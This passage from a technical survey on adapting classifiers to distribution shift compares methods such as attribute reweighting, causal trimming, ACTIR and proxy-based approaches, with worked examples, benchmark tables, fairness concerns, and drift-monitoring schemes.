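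The AUC of an unadapted model fell steadily as the association moved away from its source value. Models trained to ignore z, either through logit adjustment alone or on data with equal numbers of each pair, had a roughly constant AUC. The adapted model's AUC followed a U-shaped curve, matching that of the models that ignored z in the middle and exceeding it on both sides. Larger batches brought the adapted model's AUC closer to that of a version given the true proportions.

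A small calculation reproduces this pattern. In it, as before, the two labels are equally common, and core features c indicate the right label 80% of the time, independently of z given the label. The source model learned from data in which z matched the label 90% of the time.

| How often z matches the label in the target | AUC of source model | AUC using c only | AUC after ideal adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
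| 10% | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

At 50%, knowing z does not change the probability of either label, so the best adapted model ignores it. The two ends of the curve are equally high because an adapted model can predict the opposite of z, as in the earlier example. Sun and colleagues point out that, for purely spurious associations, the invariant model is a special case of their own, adapted to an imagined target in which y and z are independent.

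The curves had the same shape when the researchers trained a network directly on the CheXpert images instead of on features from an existing model, and when they used decision trees instead of a network for MNIST. However, they created all these targets by changing how often each pair occurred, so p(x|y, z) stayed fixed. The experiments therefore measure the gain when the assumption is true, but not how often it is true when a model moves between hospitals.

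### Why it helped on Waterbirds and not on CivilComments

Four standard datasets provide a less controlled test: Waterbirds, MNLI, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, a model predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and z is the celebrity's sex. In CivilComments, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and z is whether the comment concerns a minority group. The table shows average accuracy and the share of the most common pair, as a rough guide to the size of the shift.

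| Dataset | Most common pair, source → target | Unadapted accuracy (%) | Adapted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44% → 49% | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| Waterbirds | 73% → 39% | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| MNLI | 49% → 49% | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| CivilComments | 55% → 65% | 88.0 | 85.0 |

In Waterbirds, birds on an unexpected background are rare in the source but common in the target. An unadapted model relies too much on the background, and the correction reduces that reliance. In CelebA and MNLI, the proportions barely change between source and target, so there is little to correct.

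In CivilComments, the most common (y, z) pair becomes even more common. Sun and colleagues explain that ordinary training had already led the unadapted model to use features that suit this majority, an advantage their method could not match by adjusting probabilities. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If p(x|y, z) were fixed and all the probabilities were exact, no predictor could have a higher average accuracy than the adapted one. The three-point loss must therefore come from inexact probabilities, a poor estimate of p_t(y, z), or a change in the kinds of comments within each group.

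The accuracies for each group are consistent with an incomplete correction. Adaptation lowered accuracy on the two groups with label 0 from about 96% to 92% and 87%, and raised it on the two groups with label 1 from 55% and 52% to 70% and 71%. The adapted model still favoured the rarer label more than was best for average accuracy, perhaps because logit adjustment had trained it as if all groups were equally common.

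### The cost of recording the attribute

The correction requires training data with a value of z for each example. To see how many values they needed, Sun and colleagues removed up to 94% of them, trained a model to predict the missing ones, and used its probabilities instead. Average accuracy fell by less than one point on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, CivilComments, it fell from 85.0% to 80.4%, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 79.3% to 66.6%, though they conclude that accuracy barely drops. They kept all the values of z in the validation data, which they used to choose settings.

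A developer must also decide which attributes to record. Recording more makes a fixed p(x|y, z) more plausible, since fewer things can change unnoticed, but it multiplies the number of label-attribute combinations. Two labels and ten yes-or-no attributes give 2,048 combinations, far more than a batch of 512 images can contain.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*, keep the same assumption but avoid listing the combinations. If p(x|y, z) is fixed, then

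p_t(y|x, z) ∝ p_t(y|z) × p_s(y|x, z) / p_s(y|z)

One network learns the ratio on the right, which can be reused at every site. A second network estimates p_t(y|z) at the new site from unlabelled cases, and it can take a continuous attribute such as age as a number. In tests on skin-cancer images and chest radiographs, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives. The tests did not include Sun and colleagues' method, so it is unclear how much the change improves accuracy.

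Nguyen and colleagues state that z must include every relevant confounder and that all training sites must record it. The new site can lack z because they train the networks to accept a placeholder for it. Accuracy fell only slightly without z, but the method then estimates only p_t(y) and reuses the source ratio p_s(y|x)/p_s(y). This is correct only under ordinary label shift, where p(x|y) stays fixed, so a change in the association between z and y can cause errors.

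Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, commit to a different structure, in which stable and unstable features are independent given the label. If the two labels are equally common, a model can then combine its two predictions by adding their log-odds:

logit p = logit p_stable + logit p_unstable

This is how 80% and 90% combined to give 97% in the confidence-filter example. The method uses the stable predictions to relearn what the unstable features mean in each new domain. It therefore depends on an earlier method to find a stable predictor.

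### Removing the attribute instead

A developer who distrusts unstable features can also remove them at test time. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) assume that causal factors x_C and non-causal factors x_N together produce the input, and that only x_N shifts while p(x_C) and p(y|x_C) stay fixed. The share of each label must then stay fixed too, since it follows from those two distributions.

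The method needs no record of z in the training data. Instead, it needs a way to alter the non-causal factors of an input without altering the causal ones:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by changing the colour of the stain on a tissue slide.
2. Pass the original and the copies through the network, which turns each into a vector.
3. Find the directions e₁, e₂, … along which these vectors vary most, using principal component analysis.
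4. Subtract the input's component along the first m of these directions.

If v is the original vector, the trimmed vector is

v̂ = v − Σ (v · e_i) e_i, with the sum over i from 1 to m

The network scores each class by comparing the input's vector with a stored vector for that class. The method trims these stored vectors in the same way and averages the results over successive batches.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues prove conditions under which trimming corrects a mistake. With two classes, the remaining directions must favour the right class, and the removed directions must favour the wrong class more strongly. If the removed directions contribute −3 to the right class's lead and the rest contribute +2, the model is wrong before trimming and right afterwards. With contributions of +3 and −2, trimming would turn a correct prediction into a mistake, and an engineer cannot tell the two cases apart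 without the label.

The table compares the method on five datasets with no adaptation and with the best of three other methods that also avoid gradient updates. Scores are percentages, using F1 (which combines precision and recall) for Birdcalls, worst-group accuracy for CivilComments, and ordinary accuracy for the other three.

| Dataset | What the altered copies varied | No adaptation | Best of three others | Trimming |
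|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdcalls | Colours of the sound's spectrogram, to imitate microphone settings | 22.7 | 27.0 | 31.1 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | Stain colour | 62.3 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| CivilComments | Added sentences that mention demographic groups | 55.4 | 56.4 | 71.8 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | General image changes | 41.8 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs) | General image changes | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.3 |

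The gains over no adaptation are 8 to 16 points on the first three datasets, where the researchers knew which features to vary, but less than 2 points on the last two, where they did not know the source of the shift. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing which features to vary. Liu, Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that choosing suitable alterations requires prior knowledge of the data. They also tuned every method's settings by its performance on the test data, which a developer without target labels could not do.

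Altering the copies can also remove useful information. The general image changes preserved shape but altered colour, and colour helps people recognise a strawberry. In the tests, this loss was evidently smaller than the benefit.

Whether to use an unstable feature or remove it depends on the shift. Suppose again that c is right 80% of the time and that an attribute matches the label in 90% of source cases. The table lists each method's error if it works perfectly under its own assumption.

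| Change in the target | Reweighting pairs | Trimming |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded attribute now matches the label 10% of the time | 10% | 20% |
| Label 1 falls from 50% to 5% of cases, and the recorded attribute becomes unrelated to the label | 5% | 20% |
| An unrecorded attribute now matches the label 10% of the time | 90% | 20% |

In the first row, both assumptions hold, but trimming discards a useful feature. In the second row, only the reweighting assumption holds. Label 1 is now so rare that always predicting 0 is best, but the trimmed model still follows c as if the labels were balanced.

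In the third row, the advantage shifts to trimming. Suppose the developer recorded each patient's sex, but the network relies on the hospital's metal token. Sex has no association with the label, and the two labels remain equally common, so the estimated proportions of the pairs do not change, and neither do the predictions. The model continues to follow a token that is now wrong 90% of the time. p(x|y, z) has changed because films of patients with the same sex and diagnosis now carry different tokens. Trimming can help if the developer makes copies with the token covered or replaced, and if the directions removed contain nothing about the lungs. Neither method helps if the meaning of c changes, for instance because new annotators use a different definition of pneumonia.

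### Several sources and a few target labels

When nobody has recorded the attribute or knows how to alter it, a method can instead use differences between several labelled source domains, as Jiang and Veitch (2022) do in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*. They assume that the label y causes the input and that only the distribution of a hidden confounder varies between domains. The confounder links y to an unobserved z, so its distribution determines how strongly the two are associated.

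Their method, ACTIR, divides the prediction for domain e into two parts:

f_e(x) = g(x) + M_e h(x)

Here g(x) should depend only on the part of the input that z does not affect, and h(x) only on the part that z does affect. M_e is a small linear correction for each domain. In a new domain, g can make predictions immediately, and a few labelled examples are enough to learn a new correction.

The training penalty is based on a condition implied by the causal graph, g(x) ⊥ h(x) | y. Other pairs of functions can satisfy this condition, so it does not identify the true division. The penalty is also weaker than the condition, because it requires only that a certain average be zero. Jiang and Veitch do not claim that training is guaranteed to recover the right parts.

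The experiments are nevertheless encouraging. In a simulation, the stable feature was right 75% of the time, while the unstable one was right 95% and 70% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% in the test domain. ACTIR's accuracy was 74.8% without adaptation and 89.3% after adapting to ten labelled examples from the test domain, close to the 90% a model could reach by predicting the opposite of what the unstable feature indicates. On coloured MNIST, ten labels raised its accuracy from 70.3% to 85.3%.

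It was less successful on the sketches in PACS, scoring 62.1% compared with 65.4% for ordinary training. All three training domains were in colour, and Jiang and Veitch suspect they were not diverse enough to teach the model which features would change.

### When each input remains equally strong evidence

Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, relax label shift without using an attribute at all. Their assumption, *general conditional shift*, allows p(x|y) to change by a factor that depends on the input but not on the label:

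p_t(x|y) = h(x) p_s(x|y) for every label y

For example, suppose each film shows clear signs of pneumonia, is ambiguous, or shows clear signs of health. In the source data, the proportions are 60%, 20% and 20% among sick patients and 20%, 20% and 60% among healthy ones. If a worse scanner makes ambiguous films three times as common and clear ones half as common in both groups, the proportions become 30%, 60% and 10% for the sick and 10%, 60% and 30% for the healthy. Although p(x|y) has changed, a film with clear signs of pneumonia is still three times as likely to come from a sick patient as from a healthy one when the two groups are the same size.

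The unknown factor h(x) cancels when Bayes' rule compares the labels:

p_t(y|x) = p_t(y) h(x) p_s(x|y) / Σ p_t(y′) h(x) p_s(x|y′)

The correction is therefore the same as for ordinary label shift. Lang and Liu prove that unlabelled target inputs identify both h and the new label proportions if every label occurs in the target and no class's input distribution is a weighted sum of the others'.

The choice of h is constrained, even though h could apparently explain any change in p(x). The probabilities in p_t(x|y) must add up to 1 for every label, so the average of h over each class must be 1. In the two-input example, those two requirements force h to equal 1 for both a and b, which leaves only ordinary label shift. The maximum-likelihood label proportions satisfy these same requirements, so the usual estimate remains correct under the broader assumption.

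Lang and Liu motivate their assumption with the example of COVID-19, after which patients with a given disease could have different symptoms. The assumption covers this change only if the frequency of each symptom pattern changes by the same factor for every disease. If a new variant makes coughing more common only among infected people, a cough becomes stronger evidence of infection, and the correction no longer applies.

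### Clues to a hidden cause

In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) study changes in the frequency of a hidden subgroup that affects all the observed data, so neither the covariate shift nor the label shift assumption holds. They assume that the source data include a *proxy*, which gives indirect information about the subgroup (as a patient's neighbourhood might about poverty), and a *concept*, a variable that helps relate the inputs to the label.

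They prove that these variables, together with unlabelled target inputs, identify the best target predictor, even if the target data include neither the proxy nor the concept. In their experiments, the method does better than corrections for covariate shift or label shift alone, but performance deteriorates as the shift changes in size.

The method in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) does not need to reconstruct the hidden variable. One version uses a concept that lies between the inputs and the label. Another uses several source domains in which the hidden variable has different distributions. In the paper's experiments, the method outperformed those that try to recover the hidden variable explicitly. The methods in both papers require suitable additional variables or domains, and an engineer who has only a trained image classifier may have neither.

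For tasks in which the input causes the label, the causal fine-tuning method of Yu and colleagues instead assumes that the hidden confounder is as common after the shift as before but affects the input differently. With the further assumptions mentioned earlier, it aims to estimate p(y|do(x)), the label distribution that would result from setting the input directly, which breaks the input's link with the confounder. The method uses no target data, so it prepares for a shift during training instead of adapting to it.

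### Should a model use a patient's sex?

Even a correct adjustment can be objectionable. Suppose that 30% of the men and 10% of the women in a target population have a disease, and that a certain film is four times as likely to come from a sick patient as from a healthy one of the same sex. The correct probability of disease given that film is 63% for a man and 31% for a woman. A hospital that treats everyone above 50% would treat the man but not the woman, although their films are equally strong evidence of disease.

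Glocker and other researchers warn that X-ray models that encode sex or age may produce biased diagnoses. Sun and colleagues reply that the same information allows a model to adapt to populations with different demographics, in ways that can benefit every group. They also argue that rules for equal treatment often exist to make models work well across such populations, which is what their method is designed to do.

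However, they accept that forbidding the use of z can be justified regardless of accuracy, and that developers should check whether a particular use is beneficial. Adaptation can also hide a measurement problem. If clinicians in the target domain record y or z by a different standard, the new proportions may reflect that difference and bias the results.

Their own tests show that a higher average does not guarantee a benefit for every group. On CheXpert they reported AUC for each target population as a whole, so those results do not show whether men and women both gained. The benchmark datasets allow a comparison by group. For models chosen by worst-group accuracy, adaptation raised that accuracy from 88.4% to 93.7% on Waterbirds, where the rare groups had become more common, but lowered it from 76.3% to 63.8% on MNLI. On CelebA, where z is sex, worst-group accuracy fell from 84.7% to 51.3%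 because a correction that aims for the highest average accuracy gives little weight to a rare combination of sex and hair colour.

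## Can a method work out the structure from the data?

Reweighting, trimming and the label-shift correction each work when their own assumption holds, so a developer could try to find out which assumption holds before choosing a method. The theorem on fixed constraints does not rule this out. A bigger obstacle is that the same unlabelled inputs can fit more than one assumption. Telling which one holds requires extra information, such as labelled data from several sites, experience from earlier deployments, or a few labels from the target.

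### Testing how an attribute relates to the label

Kaur and colleagues describe tests for labelled data from several domains in which someone has recorded the spurious attribute z. Here e is the domain, such as the hospital:

1. If z and y are independent, z is an independent attribute.
2. If they are associated, check whether y ⊥ e | z. If so, the relation is selected.
3. If that fails, check whether x ⊥ e | z, y. If so, the relation is causal, and otherwise it is confounded.

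The tests work because the domain affects z. For a selected attribute, the path from the domain to the label is e → z → S ← y, and conditioning on z closes it. For a causal attribute, z is a collider on e → z ← y, so conditioning on z makes y depend on e. This path continues through c to the image, and conditioning on y as well closes it. For a confounded attribute, z and y are both colliders on e → z ← u → y ← c → x, so conditioning on both opens the path.

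In coloured MNIST, for example, one colour usually goes with label 1. About 90% of the digits in that colour have label 1 in one training domain, compared with 80% in the other, which rules out selection. Digits with the same label and colour look alike in both domains, so the relation is causal.

Kaur and colleagues require that the data include every attribute, that all attributes associated with the label have the same type of relation to it, and that the core features c have the same distribution in every domain. The tests also require z to vary with the domain. Otherwise, y ⊥ e | z holds under all three relations, and the tests would label every associated attribute as selected.

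Kaur and colleagues state that when the distribution of c differs between domains, observed data cannot distinguish the three relations, and a person has to specify which one holds. This is because the graph then links the domain to both y and x through c, so both conditional independences fail whichever relation is true. Someone who ran the tests would classify every associated attribute as confounded.

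Small NORB is such a dataset because each domain contains different toys. The tests would therefore misclassify lighting as confounded and lead to the constraint f(x) ⊥ z | e, which was about nine points less accurate than the correct one in the earlier comparison. So the tests would fail on one of the datasets where knowing the structure helped most.

Kaur and colleagues argue that the type of relation is easier to obtain than a full causal graph. For example, someone who knows how hospitals prepare tissue slides can say whether the staining depends on the diagnosis. Tests for the type of relation need labels in every domain, so an engineer can't run them on an unlabelled target. They show how z and y became associated in the training data, but the target may differ in some other way.

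### When do unlabelled inputs identify the best action?

An engineer may not need to know the full structure. In a preprint, Jhawar and Wang ask whether unlabelled evidence determines which action on a fixed list is best. They define a *world* as a target distribution p_t(x, y) plus the way the inputs arrive, including their order and the batch size. The *evidence* is whatever summary of the inputs the engineer consults, such as the model's average confidence.

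Let Θ(Q) be the set of worlds that the engineer considers possible and that give the evidence the same distribution Q. Let A*(θ) be the set of best actions in world θ. The best action is *identifiable* if

∩ A*(θ) ≠ ∅, with the intersection over all θ in Θ(Q)

This means that at least one action is best in every world that fits the evidence.

Suppose that, in the two-input example, the engineer has ruled out a reversal but cannot decide between covariate shift and label shift. If *a* makes up 62% of the target inputs, the probability that an input *b* has label 1 is 20% under covariate shift and 37% under label shift. The source rule is best in both cases, so the best action is identifiable even though the structure is not. The same is true whenever the share of *a* is between 32% and 68%, but at 74% the two structures require different rules.

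Theorem 1, which covers two targets with the same evidence but different best actions, applies to the 74% case. For any given evidence, a selector chooses each action with the same probability under both targets. If it picks the best action for one target with probability p₀ and the best action for the other with probability p₁, then p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1 because these actions differ. When the targets are equally likely, the selector is therefore right with probability at most one half. If every wrong choice adds at least Δ to the expected loss, the average extra loss is at least Δ/2.

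In these terms, Theorem 2 means that a rule can avoid all extra loss exactly when the best action is identifiable. The theorem assumes that the selector knows the distribution of the evidence exactly, but a real selector has to estimate it. Whether the best action is identifiable also depends on which worlds the engineer considers possible. If those worlds include both covariate shift and the reversal, the best action is not identifiable at any share of *a*. The engineer therefore still has to make an assumption about p(y|x), and does so by choosing which worlds to consider possible.

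Theorem 3 is the source of the earlier rule that recentring a small batch helps only if the sensor change is large enough. In the one-dimensional model, with class means −μ and +μ, let σ be the standard deviation within each class and δ the sensor change. For a small δ, leaving the threshold alone adds an error roughly proportional to δ². RECENTER removes the shift but introduces a random error, because it estimates the new mean from n readings. The variance of that estimate is (μ² + σ²)/n, and the error it adds is proportional to this variance, with the same constant. The two costs are therefore equal when δ is about

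δ_c ≈ √(μ² + σ²) / √n

Jhawar and Wang prove that there is exactly one such crossing point for every batch size. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, it is about 0.56 for 16 readings, 0.28 for 64 and 0.14 for 256. Four fifths of the variance comes from μ², because a batch may by chance contain more positive than negative cases. A small batch is therefore unreliable even if the sensor is precise.

Batch size also affected the best action in tests on CIFAR-100-C, although these tests do not follow the formula directly. In the subset that Jhawar and Wang checked, the best action differed from the one for batches of 200 images in half the cases for batches of 20, 17% for batches of 100, and 29% for batches of 500.

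### Learning from earlier deployments

An engineer with many past deployments could train a selector to match actions to evidence. Jhawar and Wang simulated this with the same five options as before. They used labels to measure how well each option worked in each simulated deployment, then trained selectors to choose among the options from unlabelled evidence alone. They tested the selectors on deployments with types of corruption or pairs of domains that the selectors had not been trained on.

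They also re-ran MORPHEUS, an existing selector that predicts, before any adaptation, how well each method will perform. One version uses the entropy of the model's predictions, and another uses the geometry of its internal representations. The table shows the average extra error in percentage points, compared with the best option for each deployment, and how often the selector chose that option.

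| Evidence available to the selector | CIFAR-100-C: extra error | CIFAR-100-C: best choice | DomainNet-126: extra error | DomainNet-126: best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (never adapt) | 4.98 | 50.2% | 1.93 | 45.6% |
| MORPHEUS, entropy | 4.14 | 53.0% | 4.89 | 46.7% |
| MORPHEUS, geometry | 1.17 | 67.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Detailed output statistics, ignoring order | 1.25 | 65.0% | 1.93 | 45.6% |
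| Output statistics from successive windows | 0.31 | 76.6% | 0.03 | 93.3% |

These results support diagnosing first, since several selectors came much closer to the best choice than never adapting did. But a selector can also do worse than never adapting, as the entropy version of MORPHEUS did on DomainNet-126.

Evidence about order mattered because some deployments differed only in the order of their images. In 82 such pairs from CIFAR-100-C, reordering the images changed which option was best by a clear margin. The selector that used successive windows changed its choice in 92.7% of these pairs, but MORPHEUS never did, because its evidence was the same for both orders. Jhawar and Wang's Proposition 1 states more generally that the best action cannot be identified from evidence that ignores order if that action depends on order.

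On DomainNet-126, a summary of 11 numbers did as well as one with 2,990. These 11 numbers measure how the unadapted model's confidence, scores and predicted classes vary and drift across successive windows. A linear model using them chose the best option in 92.2% of deployments, so the improvement did not require a complicated selector.

However, this benchmark makes the choice unusually easy. ROID was best in 48 of the 54 deployments with shuffled streams, and leaving the model alone was best in all 36 with ordered streams. A rule that chose between the two by stream order alone would be right in 84 of 90 deployments, which is also 93.3%. The selectors may have learned little more than how to recognise an ordered stream. When Jhawar and Wang held out every deployment whose source model was trained on clip art, the average extra error rose to 1.17 points, though never adapting would have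 added 2.52.

The advantage of order also disappeared when Jhawar and Wang randomised how the CIFAR-100-C streams were built. After training on such deployments, the geometry version of MORPHEUS averaged 0.21 points of extra error, compared with 0.34 for the selector that used successive windows. They conclude that no type of evidence is best for every family of deployments.

Both benchmarks keep the original image labels, so these results are not evidence that a selector could recognise a reversal like the one in the two-input example.

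Another option is to estimate each adapted model's accuracy. AETTA does this without labels, and TTALine uses a relation between accuracy and how often models agree. Some selection criteria also require running every candidate before comparing them. Running them all provides more information about the candidates but none about the missing labels, so Garg and colleagues' impossibility result still applies.

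Estimators can also learn from labelled data in other target domains by relating accuracy to a measure of how far the inputs have shifted. Garg and colleagues found that this relation can vary substantially with the type of shift. An estimator trained on blurred images might therefore be unreliable for images of unfamiliar subjects.

### What several source domains add

A second labelled site can show how the data have changed in the past. In the two-input example, suppose that *a* makes up 60% of the inputs at another hospital. Under covariate shift, 20% of the *b* inputs there should have label 1, compared with 33% under label shift. With enough labelled cases, the developer can tell which shift occurred. Applying the answer to a new hospital still assumes that the new hospital differs in the same way.

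Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, turn this idea into a formal result. They assume that an invertible function produces each input from hidden factors. Most factors have the same distribution in every domain, but n_s of them vary, such as those describing the background of a photograph. In domain d, each varying factor s is a monotonic function of a standard version s̃, meaning a function that always rises or always falls:

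s = f_d(s̃)

The label depends on the fixed factors and the standard versions of the varying factors in the same way in every domain, and p(y) does not change. A method that recovers f_d for the target can convert each s back to s̃, then apply a classifier trained on the source labels. Unlike an invariant predictor, this classifier can use the information in the varying factors.

Kong and colleagues prove that 2n_s + 1 sufficiently different domains are enough to identify each of the n_s varying factors, apart from their order and scale. Five domains are therefore enough for two varying factors, no matter how many factors are fixed. The fixed factors can be identified only as a group, which is why the result is called partial. In simulations with two varying and two fixed factors, a recovery score with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.63 with three domains to 0.77 with five and 0.88 with nine.

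The method also did well on real images, averaging 93.5% accuracy on PACS, compared with 91.3% for the best earlier method and 76.6% for training on the sources alone. The theory does not guarantee this result, because the theorem would require nine domains for the four factors that were allowed to vary, and PACS has only four domains.

Most of the improvement also came from entropy minimisation, a familiar heuristic. With only the classification loss, the method reached 82.1% on PACS. Adding entropy minimisation on the target raised this to 92.0%, and the theory-based part of the loss added another 1.5 points. On Office-Home, another collection of images from four domains, the corresponding gains were 8.6 and 0.4 points. The method also trains on the unlabelled target inputs, so it is domain adaptation and would need retraining for each new target.

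Behnam and Wang's "structure-agnostic" method does not require the developer to name the structure, but it considers only three candidates. They explain that "structure-agnostic" refers to the learner's prior knowledge, not to the range of structures considered. The three candidates cover all cases only if the domain acts through hidden confounders and does not directly change the relation between x and y. A hospital that adopts a new definition of pneumonia would violate this condition. The theory behind the method's conditional independence tests also assumes additive noise.

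The number of domains also limits the method. In simulations with three domains and only 2,000 cases, it identified the structure in at least 89% of runs. Behnam and Wang report that it was unstable with only two domains, although two meet the formal minimum.

The method provides a measure of confidence, based on the margin in weight between its top two candidates. On PACS, this margin was large when the held-out domain was photographs or sketches and smaller when it was paintings or cartoons. In simulations with a known structure, the method was correct in 86% of runs with margins as large as those for photographs and sketches, and in 65% of runs with margins like those for paintings and cartoons.

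Behnam and Wang also tested a process in which x and y influence each other, which none of the three structures describes. The method chose the same structure in all five runs but gave the top two candidates nearly equal weight, so a developer who checked the weights would have had some warning. Its accuracy was still 73.9%, compared with 61.2% for ordinary training, so the method can produce a useful model even when the structure it chooses is wrong.

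### How many target labels are enough?

A few target labels can be enough to tell covariate shift from label shift if the engineer chooses the cases well. In the two-input example with 74% *a*, the *b* inputs are the most useful to label. An engineer who labels 15 of them and infers label shift if at least seven have label 1 will be wrong about 2% of the time under either shift. Finding 15 *b* inputs takes about 58 unlabelled cases.

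An engineer who has several candidate models can skip the diagnosis and compare them directly. Only inputs on which the models disagree are informative, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong. Suppose two models for a binary label disagree on 10% of inputs, and one is 5 percentage points more accurate overall. The better model is then right on 75% of the disagreements. If the engineer labels nine of those inputs and picks the model that is right on most of them, it will be the better model about 95% of the time.

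Smaller gaps take far more labels to detect. If the gap is 1 point, the better model is right on only 55% of the disagreements, and identifying it as reliably takes about 270 labels. A wrong choice loses only that 1 point, so an engineer may reasonably stop labeling earlier.

These calculations assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the relevant inputs and that the labels follow the target's own standard. If a radiologist from the original hospital labels the Indiana films, the labels will not show a difference in how the two hospitals define pneumonia. The engineer also needs new labels if the shift keeps changing.

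Small labelled samples also helped in two experiments described earlier. Jiang and Veitch used ten labels, and the other experiment used fewer than 300. Neither result sets a general minimum. For example, a random sample of 300 could easily miss a shift that affects one patient in a hundred.

### Detecting a change and declining to adapt

When labels are unavailable or delayed, a system can monitor its inputs for changes and hold off adapting until someone has investigated them. Garg and colleagues note that detecting such changes is possible but difficult.

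A monitor can treat detection as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In the two-input example, *a* and *b* are equally common in the source. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.48 for every *a* and by 0.52 for every *b*, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance of an alarm is at most 1%, however long the stream runs. If the share of *a* rises to 74%, the alarm comes after about 40 inputs on average.

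The alarm takes equally long to go off under covariate, label and concept shift, so it shows that the inputs have changed but not whether the model has become less accurate.

Protected Test-Time Adaptation applies betting to the entropy of a model's predictions. It tests whether the entropies still follow their source distribution, and uses evidence of a change to control updates that bring them back towards it. This can prevent updates when nothing has changed. But in the two-input example, the source model is 80% confident about both *a* and *b*. Its entropy is therefore the same for every input, so a monitor based on entropy would miss all three shifts.

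*Risk monitoring* tracks the model's errors instead, which requires labels or an assumption that lets the monitor estimate errors without them. With labels, a monitor could multiply its score by 4 after each mistake and by 0.25 after each correct prediction. If the error rate is still at most 20%, the chance of a false alarm is again no more than 1%. After the reversal, the score takes about seven labelled cases on average to pass 100. Under label shift, the source rule's error stays at 20%, so the monitor would not detect that "always 1" had become the better rule.

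Declining to adapt can be riskier than adapting. Suppose again that only covariate shift and label shift are possible. If 74% of inputs are *a*, keeping the source rule adds at most 10 percentage points of error over the best rule, while switching to "always 1" can add 15.6. If 80% are *a*, keeping the source rule can add 20 points, while switching can add 12. At 80%, every *b* would have label 1 under label shift, compared with 20% of them under covariate shift, so labelling three *b* inputs would almost settle which shift occurred.
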